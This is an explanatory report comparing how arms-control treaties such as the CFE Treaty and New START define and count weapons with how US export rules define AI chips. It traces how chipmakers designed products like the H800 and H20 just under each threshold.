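# Treaty Definitions and Counting Rules as Models for Classifying AI Chips

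## What treaty definitions and counting rules do

Arms control agreements limit weapons, or trade in the goods that states can use to make them, by number, type or use. A cap on tanks or missiles has no effect until the parties agree on what counts as a tank or missile and how much each one adds to the total, and much of the text of these treaties covers those two points. A treaty-limited item is an object that a treaty defines, counts and caps. A counting rule sets how much each item adds to a party's total, regardless of what the item actually carries or does. Researchers have recently looked to these treaties as models for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), because training the largest AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can find and count.

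A treaty limit applies only to what its definitions cover. Before the First World War, the European powers banned poison gas, but only gas released from projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from canisters instead. The defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the wording technically allowed this. Germany's enemies could still protest under an older, vaguer rule against poison, but that rule did not prevent the attack.

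Good drafting alone does not make a treaty work, though. Lamberth and Scharre think that fear of retaliation in kind does most to keep states within a limit, and that simple, total bans survive wartime better than rules with exceptions. They make a large exception for the American and Soviet nuclear treaties, which had complicated rules about what each side could build but had the advantages of only two parties and limits that applied in peacetime. A cap on AI chips would also need complicated rules. Hospitals, banks and search engines run on the same hardware as the systems that worry people, so a total ban is unlikely, and a cap would depend more on its definitions than a ban would.

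### Four questions for the drafters

Whoever drafts such a regime has to decide which objects it covers, how much each object counts, when an object enters or leaves the count, and who may change the rules.

Deciding which items a treaty covers is harder than naming a category. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) of 1990 applied to all battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in its area, with seven exceptions. The official US commentary, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, lists these as items still in manufacture, items used only for research and development, historical collections, equipment awaiting disposal, equipment awaiting export, certain vehicles and helicopters of internal security forces, and equipment crossing the area within seven days. Each exception is reasonable, but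 a state could use any of them to hide equipment, so the negotiators allowed states to claim an exception only in line with their normal practice. A state that had always kept about 50 tanks for research could not suddenly claim the exception for 500, and on the American reading the burden of proof lay with the state claiming it. Chips also sit in factories, laboratories and customs sheds, so a chip treaty would need a similar list of exceptions and a similar safeguard.

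Which limits an object counts towards may depend on where it is. Under the CFE Treaty, a tank in a designated storage site counted towards the ceiling of 20,000 for its group of states, but not towards the lower ceiling of 16,500 for tanks in active units. A treaty may also assign an object a fixed number. Under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each missile counted for the warheads it carried, while each heavy bomber counted as one warhead. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) adds that a conventional warhead on a ballistic missile also counted towards the nuclear limit.

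A treaty needs rules for when items enter and leave the count, since otherwise a party can meet a ceiling by relabelling them. Under New START, missiles and launchers counted until their owner converted or eliminated them by procedures in the treaty's protocol. Conversion means altering an item so that it no longer counts.

The power to amend a treaty matters most when technology changes. American officials complained in 2019 that Russia was developing new strategic weapons that would fall outside New START's limits. The treaty allowed the two governments to extend it by up to five years, which they did in 2021 by exchanging diplomatic notes, without a new Senate vote. But covering new kinds of weapons would have required an agreement they never reached. The parties to the CFE Treaty agreed on an adapted version in 1999, but it never took effect because most of them refused to ratify it until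 Russia withdrew its troops from Moldova and Georgia.

### Defining a count and verifying it

A treaty's definitions settle what is counted, and verification checks whether the numbers a party declares are true. Treaties have broken down because of problems with either one, even when the other was sound.

Soon after signing the CFE Treaty, the Soviet Union maintained that tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in its naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and Strategic Rocket Forces did not count under it. The other 21 signatories disagreed. The dispute was about which equipment the treaty covered, so counting the equipment would not have resolved it. It held up ratification for months, until two legally binding statements settled it.

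New START later had the opposite problem. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, it stopped inspections and data exchanges but promised to stay within the central limits. Both sides still knew what a deployed warhead was, but the United States could no longer check Russia's count, so it is hard to be sure whether Russia kept its promise. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

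Most work on AI treaties so far concerns verification. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems. Under weaker systems, international inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips need not be harder than problems nuclear negotiators have already managed. His estimate of inspection costs assumes, in a footnote, that ordinary commodity chips do not offer a loophole, which depends on how a treaty defines the chips it covers.

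### The four regimes

The CFE Treaty was an agreement between the members of NATO and of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance that dissolved soon afterwards. It was meant to make a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe impossible, and it capped five categories of heavy weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each group could hold 20,000 tanks and the same number of artillery pieces, along with 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 2,000 attack helicopters and 6,800 combat aircraft. By the mid-1990s the parties had destroyed some 60,000 heavy weapons, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025). Russia stopped implementing the treaty in 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023. NATO replied that its members could not go on observing a treaty that Russia ignored, and they suspended it. The Netherlands keeps the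 official record, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* lists further suspensions, including those of Belarus, Moldova and, in December 2025, Kazakhstan. The treaty still exists legally, and Germany regards a return to it as possible in principle and intends to keep to its own national ceilings meanwhile.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) limited long-range nuclear weapons. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, counted warheads by attribution, assigning one fixed number to every missile of a type. It expired in December 2009. New START, between the United States and Russia, followed in 2011 and allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the central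 limits for another year, and Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that Moscow would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) records no timetable and no plan for arms control talks. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) confirms that no arms control negotiations are under way in any format.

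The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has fared much better. It had 193 member states in 2025. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined, and Israel had signed but never ratified. Members may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they declare certain chemicals and plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which sends inspectors. Because industry needs many of the same substances, the convention combines schedules with a purpose test. Each schedule lists chemicals subject to a given level of declaration and inspection. Under the purpose test, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its type and quantity fit a permitted purpose. Lamberth and Scharre count the convention among the most effective agreements, though they note that it has had violators.

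Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, participating governments agree on lists of goods that need an export licence. The lists usually define goods by technical parameters, and each government applies them through its own law. The arrangement is not a treaty and sets no caps. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 participants, including the United States, Russia, India, Japan and most of Europe, but not China. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block a change, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, attributes the failure of several proposed additions to a Russian veto. The members still agree on smaller matters, and in 2025 they revised entries on lasers and cameras and removed some temperature sensors. Where they could not agree, others went ahead alone. The European Union added its own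 entries in 2025, and the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes a second batch, mainly on data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment, that took effect on 20 November 2026.

### What an AI chip is

Training or running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor that does many of these calculations at once. The logic die, a rectangle of silicon of up to about 800 square millimetres, does the arithmetic. It can work only as fast as data reach it, so manufacturers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside it. The logic die and its memory share a common base, and the whole assembly is called the package. Buyers usually mean the package when they refer to a chip. The usual reference point is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022.

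A server typically holds eight such packages, and operators wire servers together into a cluster. The links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips. Training a large model splits one calculation across thousands of processors that constantly exchange results, and with slow links most of them would sit idle. Processors with slow links can still run many smaller jobs in parallel.

A chip's speed depends on the number format. FP8 uses eight bits per number instead of FP16's 16, which makes it faster but less precise. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in FP16 and about twice as many in FP8. If a rule capped "operations per second" without naming a format, its limit could be interpreted in ways that differ by a factor of two. For this reason, US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by bit length.

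Even the word "chip" needs a definition. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, puts two large logic dies in one package, so the package can be counted as one chip or two. In March 2025 Nvidia announced a rack of its next generation, Rubin, as the NVL144, a name that counted dies. By January 2026 it called the rack the NVL72, counting packages. If a treaty had capped "chips" and let the seller choose the unit, the rack's total would have fallen by half with no change in the hardware.

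### Why chips are harder to define than missiles

Several proposals for AI treaties would concentrate AI chips in places that inspectors can monitor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, has drafted an agreement on artificial superintelligence under which any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility. The definition of the regulated chips determines who must comply with such a rule. If it is too narrow, developers can build their clusters from chips that fall just outside it. A very broad definition would cover game consoles and office servers, and governments would have to register much of the electronics industry or, more likely, stop enforcing the rule.

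Missile negotiators had an easier task than negotiators of an AI chip treaty would. New START covered hundreds of large objects on each side, all in government hands, at bases whose locations the two sides exchanged. Factories make AI chips by the million, and most belong to private companies. Private ownership alone does not prevent verification, since Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities to inspectors. But uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. A chip in a crate emits no radiation. Chip packages also look much alike from outside, and a manufacturer can sell the same die at different speeds or with some of its links switched off.

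Chips also become outdated faster than missiles. The Minuteman III missile entered American service in 1970 and is still in use, so a definition that fitted it when START I was signed still fitted it 35 years later. Nvidia's best gaming card of 2022 scored higher on the US measure than its best data-centre chip of 2020, so any threshold low enough to cover the data-centre chip would also have covered the gaming card two years later.

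## How US export rules define AI chips, and how chipmakers designed around them

The United States has run the only long trial of a numerical definition of AI chips. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a licence to sell China chips that exceed certain performance thresholds, and it has revised the thresholds several times. They appear in entry 3A090 of the US control list, which covers goods that need an export licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which runs export controls, justified them by arguing that China's armed forces could use large AI models to design weapons, plan operations and recognise targets, and that developers train such models on advanced chips.

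An export rule is easier to change than a treaty because one government writes it and can amend it alone. But chipmakers had as much reason to study the rule's limits as a treaty party would. China was one of Nvidia's largest markets, and as the rule changed, Nvidia introduced products that fell just within each version's limits. These products were legal when introduced, so unlike smuggled chips, they show what the rule's definition left out rather than how well the government enforced it.

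### Total processing performance and performance density

The formula for TPP starts from the multiply-accumulate operation, one multiplication followed by one addition:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The formula includes a factor of two because data sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately. An H100 can perform about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second in FP16, which gives 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,824. In FP8 it runs twice as fast at half the bit length, so the result is the same. When formats give different results, the highest one counts, so the H100's TPP is still about 15,824 even though its 32-bit format gives only about 2,100.

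Manufacturers can also double a speed figure by assuming that many of the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. TPP excludes this doubling and uses the speed on ordinary data.

Performance density relates the speed to the size of the silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area (in square millimetres)

The applicable area includes only logic dies with three-dimensional transistors, so a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon with older, flat transistors. The H100's logic die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,824 divided by 814, or about 19.4.

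Both formulas use theoretical peak speed, which an exporter can calculate from a data sheet. Neither accounts for how fast data reach the arithmetic units from memory or other chips.

The 2022 version multiplied bit length by "TOPS", trillions of operations per second, without defining an operation. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the industry had no consistent definition either, and that a chip's score could double depending on whether a multiply-accumulate counted as one operation or two. The bureau agreed that the wording was ambiguous and wrote the TPP formula in 2023 with help from its technical advisory committee. The threshold stayed at 4,800 throughout, but the rule was enforced for a year before the meaning of its central term was settled.

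### October 2022: fast chips with fast links

Under the first version, a chip needed a licence if it both scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips, excluding memory, at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions across all its connections. Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip of 2020, narrowly met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

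Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it made the H800 in the same way from the H100, whose links run at 900 gigabytes a second. The H800 kept the H100's full 15,824 TPP, more than three times the limit. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip that stayed under one limit could exceed the other as far as engineering allowed. Nvidia reduced link speed, which hurt its customers less than reducing arithmetic speed would have.

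Slower links hurt training, but programmers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they calculate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By then the bureau had already changed the rule. In 2023 it wrote that it had learned that chips outside the definition offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

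### October 2023: performance density and the data-centre exemption

The 2023 version dropped the interconnect transfer rate from the thresholds and added density. When a commenter asked for a definition of the transfer rate, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it was retaining the parameter, but the new thresholds do not contain it. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes density as the replacement for the transfer rate, which matches the thresholds.

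| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chips sold to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | any | licence, which the bureau would normally refuse |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, which the bureau would normally refuse |
| b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | advance notice to the bureau |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | advance notice to the bureau |

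A chip now fell under the rule if it met the criteria in any of these rows. The first row covered the A800 and the H800 regardless of their interconnect bandwidth.

The density test addresses a different evasion, buying many small chips in place of one large one. If a manufacturer cut the H100's die into four and sold the quarters as separate chips, each would score about 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, and four together would do the arithmetic of one H100. But each quarter would still have the H100's density of 19.4, and because it also scores more than 1,600, it would need a licence. The pieces would avoid the density test only if each scored below 1,600 TPP, roughly a tenth of an H100. A developer could in principle build a cluster from such pieces, but would need about ten times as many chips and the wiring to connect them.

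Part b covered a middle tier of weaker chips that a rich developer could still use for training. An exporter could sell these to China after notifying the bureau, which had 25 days to review the sale and could refuse it. The notices let the bureau monitor sales just below its main limit, where the next problem was likely to appear.

The density rule alone would also have covered many gaming cards, because graphics processors do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, for example, had a TPP of about 5,285 and a density of about 8.7. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore exempted chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", provided their TPP was below 4,800. It said it did not want the thresholds to cover more and more non-data-centre chips as technology advanced.

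The RTX 4090 was above the cap, so Nvidia would have had to notify the bureau before selling it in China. It released the RTX 4090D instead, with about a tenth fewer processing units active and a TPP of about 4,707. Nvidia would have needed a licence if it had marketed the same chip for data centres, because the 4090D's density of about 7.7 was well over the 5.92 limit and its TPP was well over 1,600.

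So the 4090D was exempt because of how Nvidia described it. This made the exemption convenient for honest sellers but weak as a barrier, because buyers can put gaming cards in servers. Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers forbids data-centre use, but it is a contract with customers and has no force as an export control. The 4,800 TPP cap limited the effect of this weakness. A single 4090D has less than a third of an H100's TPP, roughly a quarter of its memory, and no fast link to other cards, so it is poorly suited to large training clusters, though it can still run small and medium-sized models.

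### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese data centres, and it reached customers in 2024. It uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die with most of the arithmetic capacity switched off, and performs about 148 trillion FP16 operations a second. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, and its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

The H20 was just under two limits, and reaching either would have put it in part b. Its TPP was 32 points, or a little over one per cent, below the 2,400 limit that applied because its density was above 1.6. Its density was about nine per cent below the 3.2 limit that applied because its TPP was above 1,600.

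The die had to be large for this to work. With the same performance, a die smaller than 740 square millimetres (2,368 ÷ 3.2) would have exceeded the density limit, so Nvidia had a regulatory reason to pay for a large die and then disable some of its circuits. Nvidia also could not use a larger die to raise performance past 2,400 TPP. Above that level, a chip fell outside part b only if its density was below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres, nearly twice the largest die that a manufacturer can print in one piece. The practical limit for a chip with a single logic die was therefore 2,400 TPP, and the H20 was just below it.

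Two smaller data-centre chips for China followed the same approach. The L20 had a TPP of about 1,912 and a density of about 3.1, just below the limit of 3.2. The L2 had a density of about 5.2 but a TPP of about 1,544, just below the 1,600 at which the density limits began to apply.

The H20 was useful because of its memory. It had 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory that delivered 4,000 gigabytes a second, while the H100 had 80 gigabytes at about 3,350. Since the export rules no longer counted the transfer rate between chips, Nvidia could also give the H20 the full 900-gigabyte-per-second links that it had slowed on the H800.

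Memory speed matters because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, the H20, which reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, can read them all about 57 times a second, so it can produce at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user. The H100 can produce about 48. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 140 billion operations, so 57 tokens a second takes about 8 trillion operations a second. The H20 can perform 296 trillion a second in FP8, so in this case nearly all its arithmetic capacity sits idle, and the capacity that Nvidia disabled would not have made it faster.

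That is the H20's best case. Operators usually serve many users together, reading the weights once for all of them, which makes arithmetic speed matter more. So does a long prompt. For training, a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100. The 2023 rule therefore did what the bureau wanted for training but left a gap for running models, a use that grew as companies deployed chatbots and agents.

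### Memory bandwidth joins the definition

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, input/output bandwidth or a combination of the two. AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308. Nvidia said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell.

The government made this change by letter to the companies and published no new threshold table at the time. A letter takes effect at once, so the recipient cannot ship a stockpile first. But firms that do not receive one cannot be sure where the limit lies, and buyers and other governments cannot check whether the US is applying it consistently. The licence requirement also did not last as a ban. In July 2025, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted, and it began offering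 the H20 again.

Memory entered the published rules in January 2026, in a less restrictive form. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the review policy for exports from the United States to China and Macau. It moved chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. These chips still need a licence, and chips at or above either limit still face a presumption of denial.

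The bureau named two chips as examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second. The government appears to have set its limits to fit products already on the market, and AMD's chip falls less than one per cent below the TPP limit.

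| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 | none |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 | 600 GB/s links (2022) |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | none |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | 600 GB/s links (2022) |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | no fast link | about 1,000 | 4,800 TPP for non-data-centre chips (2023) |
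| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | 2,400 TPP and 3.2 density (2023) |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s memory (2026) |

In 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, having learned about gaps between definitions, drafted its rules so that designers could not move memory to a place where no bandwidth figure includes it. Total memory bandwidth covers both high-bandwidth memory inside the package and ordinary graphics memory outside it. Memory that the chip reaches through its links to other devices may count as interconnect bandwidth instead, but it must count under one heading or the other.

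Three conditions make it harder to build a special model for the Chinese market. An applicant must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. The total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers, so a chip with no American customers does not qualify. A US-headquartered laboratory with no stake in the deal must also test a sample from every shipment and confirm the figures are accurate. The bureau's summary further limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, but the amended regulation omits that condition and relies on the cap.

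### The foundry presumption

All these thresholds rely on somebody knowing a chip's performance and reporting it truthfully. That is a reasonable assumption for a finished Nvidia product, but less so when a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) gets an order from an unknown customer for a die that might be part of an AI chip.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security told foundries to be suspicious of any product that combined high-bandwidth memory with more than 50 billion transistors. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes two ways this test failed. Chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the 3A090 limits, and a customer could order dies that each stayed below 50 billion, then have another company join them in one package that the foundry never saw. Contracts might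 also forbid a foundry from studying the customer's design file, which is a poor guide to performance anyway. The bureau called the danger "not hypothetical". In late 2024 analysts had opened an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei and found a die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

The foundry rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with three-dimensional transistors, the bureau presumes that the chip is a data-centre AI chip under part a of the entry. A foundry knows which process it used, so it knows whether the presumption applies.

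The 2025 rule gave the parties three ways to overcome its presumption that a chip was restricted. First, the designer could be a company the government had approved, such as Apple, Nvidia, Boeing or Tesla, or have "authorised" status, which required it to have its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed group of mostly allied countries and to report regularly to the government through the foundry. Second, the foundry could package the chip itself, outside China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and attest that its transistor count was low. Third, a packaging company from an approved list of 24 could attest to the low count.

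The count had to be below 30 billion transistors for the whole package. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was to rise to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The bureau's explanation gives no figure for 2028, although the rule was meant to set clear limits. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, dies totalling 300 square millimetres reach the 30 billion limit.

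Transistor count is a crude proxy for what the bureau cares about. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip, has 92 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, so a definition of AI chips based on transistor count alone would rank the laptop chip higher. The rule works only because known designers can take another route, which leaves the count to decide cases where the government knows little about the customer. The count is also much harder to falsify than TPP, because a foundry can estimate it from its own records without relying on the customer's account of what the chip does.

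From 19 November 2026 the bureau narrowed these routes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the clearest account of the change. Transistor attestations no longer help when the designer, or its ultimate parent company, is in one of the country groups that the United States restricts on security grounds, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The designer itself then generally has to be approved or authorised. Since the bureau looks separately at where the designer is and where its parent is, a foundry has to check both. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) likewise describes routes that now depend on the designer's location or its parent's headquarters. (The same rule controls access to data centres above a total of 12 million TPP.)

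A further provision requires a licence, whatever the destination, when a foundry or packaging company transfers a chip covered by part a for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) points out that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot become authorised, because Israel is not a listed country, and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

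For these designers, the company's identity now matters more than any measurement of the chip. Even a modest controller chip for an unapproved Malaysian firm would seem to start out under the presumption, and a low transistor count would not exempt it. The current rule probably stops more diversion than the earlier version did, but it is a much less attractive model for a treaty because it depends on one government vetting the world's chip designers and sorting them partly by nationality. States disadvantaged by that sorting would have little reason to sign.

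### Simple thresholds and industry's objections

A numerical threshold is practical because an exporter can apply it before a sale and a laboratory can test a chip against it, without either having to guess what the customer intends. It also gives chipmakers a product they can lawfully sell. The limits still restricted what Nvidia's customers received, since the H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed.

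Chipmakers will design products just below any limit, so such a product is weak evidence that the limit has failed. A better test is how much the permitted chip can do. The 2022 definition did badly on this test because it permitted the H800, which was close to an H100 for training. The 2023 definition did considerably better on training but poorly on running models. In both cases, designers kept or improved the features that the formula did not measure.

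The bureau has responded by measuring more things, which is industry's main complaint. It received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule and sorted them into 78 topics. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) commented on that rule and again on the foundry rule. Its members account for more than 99 per cent of the American industry by revenue, according to its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025). The bureau summarised the comments without naming their writers, so its summary doesn't show which objections came from the association.

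One commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or stop legitimate trade to be safe. Another estimated that it affected tens of millions of components, software products and pieces of technology, each of which somebody would have to analyse or mark. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed that so few people could understand the rule, but it simplified the text. It also defended complexity, arguing that a focused control needs more conditions than a ban on trade with a whole country.

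Commenters also objected that the 2022 rule covered any chip or computer on the control list that met the thresholds, even one that belonged under another heading, such as encryption equipment. They called this unprecedented and said that companies' compliance systems could not handle an item with two classifications. In response, the bureau added a paragraph for items above the thresholds to each of nine other entries. But it refused to exempt ordinary civilian computers that contained a single covered chip, because buyers could then obtain the chips by importing the computers.

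The rules classified some equipment by function, regardless of performance. The bureau assured a commenter that a router or network switch fell outside the computer controls even if it met the performance figures, because it was telecommunications equipment. DNA sequencers and network security appliances also fell outside them. This is sensible, but someone has to decide what kind of machine it is before applying the threshold, which can't be determined from its performance. Programmable chips pose a similar problem because they have no fixed computing function until a customer configures them. One commenter wanted a practical manual for calculating their theoretical performance. The bureau considered writing one but simplified the formula instead.

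Commenters also argued that American controls would lead foreign manufacturers to remove American parts and technology from their products, and would give the Chinese market to Chinese suppliers. The bureau accepted that Chinese firms might fill some of the gap and said it would watch for this. Improving the definition would not solve this problem, because the rule binds only those whom American law can reach. An agreement that included China would address it better.

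Companies also wanted to comment on drafts and have more time before a rule took effect, because they had to reclassify products and retrain staff. The bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile the equipment it meant to restrict. Both points are fair, and they would be stronger under a treaty, where the parties would negotiate a new threshold in the open and any of them could buy chips in the meantime. The bureau also conceded that it would need to re-evaluate its numerical parameters over time, and it has made or proposed changes to the chip rules every year since 2022.

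## How the CFE Treaty defined a tank

US rules define an AI chip almost entirely by numerical thresholds, and Nvidia designed products around each new set of them. The CFE Treaty's negotiators combined numerical thresholds with a description of a tank's purpose and a list of existing tanks. The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which sent the treaty to the US Senate with a State Department commentary on each article, explains how these parts were meant to work together.

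### Function, floors and wheels

Article II first defines a battle tank by its function. A tank is a self-propelled armoured fighting vehicle with heavy firepower, mainly from a high-velocity gun that fires directly at armoured targets. It must also move well across rough country, have strong protection, and not be designed and equipped mainly to carry troops. The article also describes such vehicles as the principal weapon of tank formations. These criteria include no figures, so two governments could disagree in good faith about what counts as heavy firepower.

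To count as a tank, a vehicle must also run on tracks, weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, and carry a gun of at least 75 mm calibre that can turn through a full circle. Another paragraph defines unladen weight as the weight without ammunition, fuel, crew, tools, spare parts, snorkels or removable reactive armour (explosive plates that weaken an incoming warhead). A vehicle's legal weight therefore doesn't depend on how its crew has loaded it.

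Three vehicles outside the tank category show what each condition does. The Soviet PT-76 has tracks and a 76 mm gun in a turret, but at about 14 tonnes it is too light to be a tank under the treaty. The ISU-152, a Soviet assault gun from the Second World War, weighs about 46 tonnes and has a 152 mm gun, but it isn't a tank because the gun points forward from a fixed housing and cannot turn through a full circle. The Soviet BMP-3 comes close to meeting all the physical requirements, with tracks, a 100 mm gun in a turret and a combat weight of nearly 19 tonnes. But it carries an infantry squad, so the functional description puts it among infantry vehicles whatever its exact unladen weight.

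Under the last sentence of the definition, any wheeled armoured fighting vehicle that enters service and meets all the other criteria is also a battle tank. According to the White House, the negotiators wrote this sentence with one vehicle in mind, the Italian Centauro, which was still in development. They had agreed that it would count as a tank once the Italian forces put it into service. The French AMX-10RC, another wheeled vehicle with a 105 mm gun, did not count because it was already in service and weighed less than 16.5 tonnes.

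The functional description takes precedence over the floors, and the negotiators indented the floors beneath it to make this clear. The commentary gives the example of a new vehicle that does a tank's job with a gun smaller than 75 mm but more effective. It would fail the floors, yet it "might very well be deemed a battle tank". The functional description gave the other states a legal basis to raise the vehicle in the Joint Consultative Group, a committee of all the parties, which could change the numbers to include it. But the group decided by consensus, so the state that built the vehicle could block the change.

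### The classes below the tank

A country could avoid a weight floor by building a slightly lighter vehicle, so the CFE negotiators added a category below tanks, the armoured combat vehicle. It covers any self-propelled vehicle with armour and cross-country capability, and has three classes. Armoured personnel carriers transport an infantry squad and usually have a weapon below 20 mm. Armoured infantry fighting vehicles also carry a squad, which can normally fire from inside, and have a cannon of 20 mm or more. Heavy armament combat vehicles weigh at least 6 tonnes unladen, have a direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm, and don't fit any of the other definitions.

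| Category | What it does | Numerical floor | Ceiling for each group of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tank | engages armoured targets with direct fire | tracked, 16.5 t, 75 mm gun with full traverse | 20,000 |
| Heavy armament combat vehicle | carries a large gun but fits no other class | 6 t, 75 mm gun | 1,500 |
| Armoured infantry fighting vehicle | carries a squad that can usually fire from inside | 20 mm cannon | 18,000, including heavy armament vehicles |
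| Armoured personnel carrier | carries a squad | none; weapon usually below 20 mm | 30,000, including the two classes above |
| Artillery | fires mainly at targets out of direct view | 100 mm calibre | 20,000 |

A state gained little by building a 16-tonne tank, just under the minimum weight for a tank, to avoid the tank ceiling. The vehicle would have counted in the heavy armament class, which had a much smaller ceiling of 1,500 vehicles for the state's whole alliance. The PT-76 and the ISU-152 are in that class. The American export rules had no tier below their middle one, so they did not cover the H20.

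Vehicles with the same hull can fall into different classes. Negotiators listed the M-24, an American light tank from the Second World War, as a heavy armament vehicle, but listed the NM-116, Norway's rebuilt M-24 with a larger gun, as a battle tank. Each weighs about 18 tonnes ready for battle, so without crew, fuel and ammunition both are close to the treaty's minimum weight for a battle tank. Few vehicles were this close to the minimum, so the two sides could agree on a class for each one by name.

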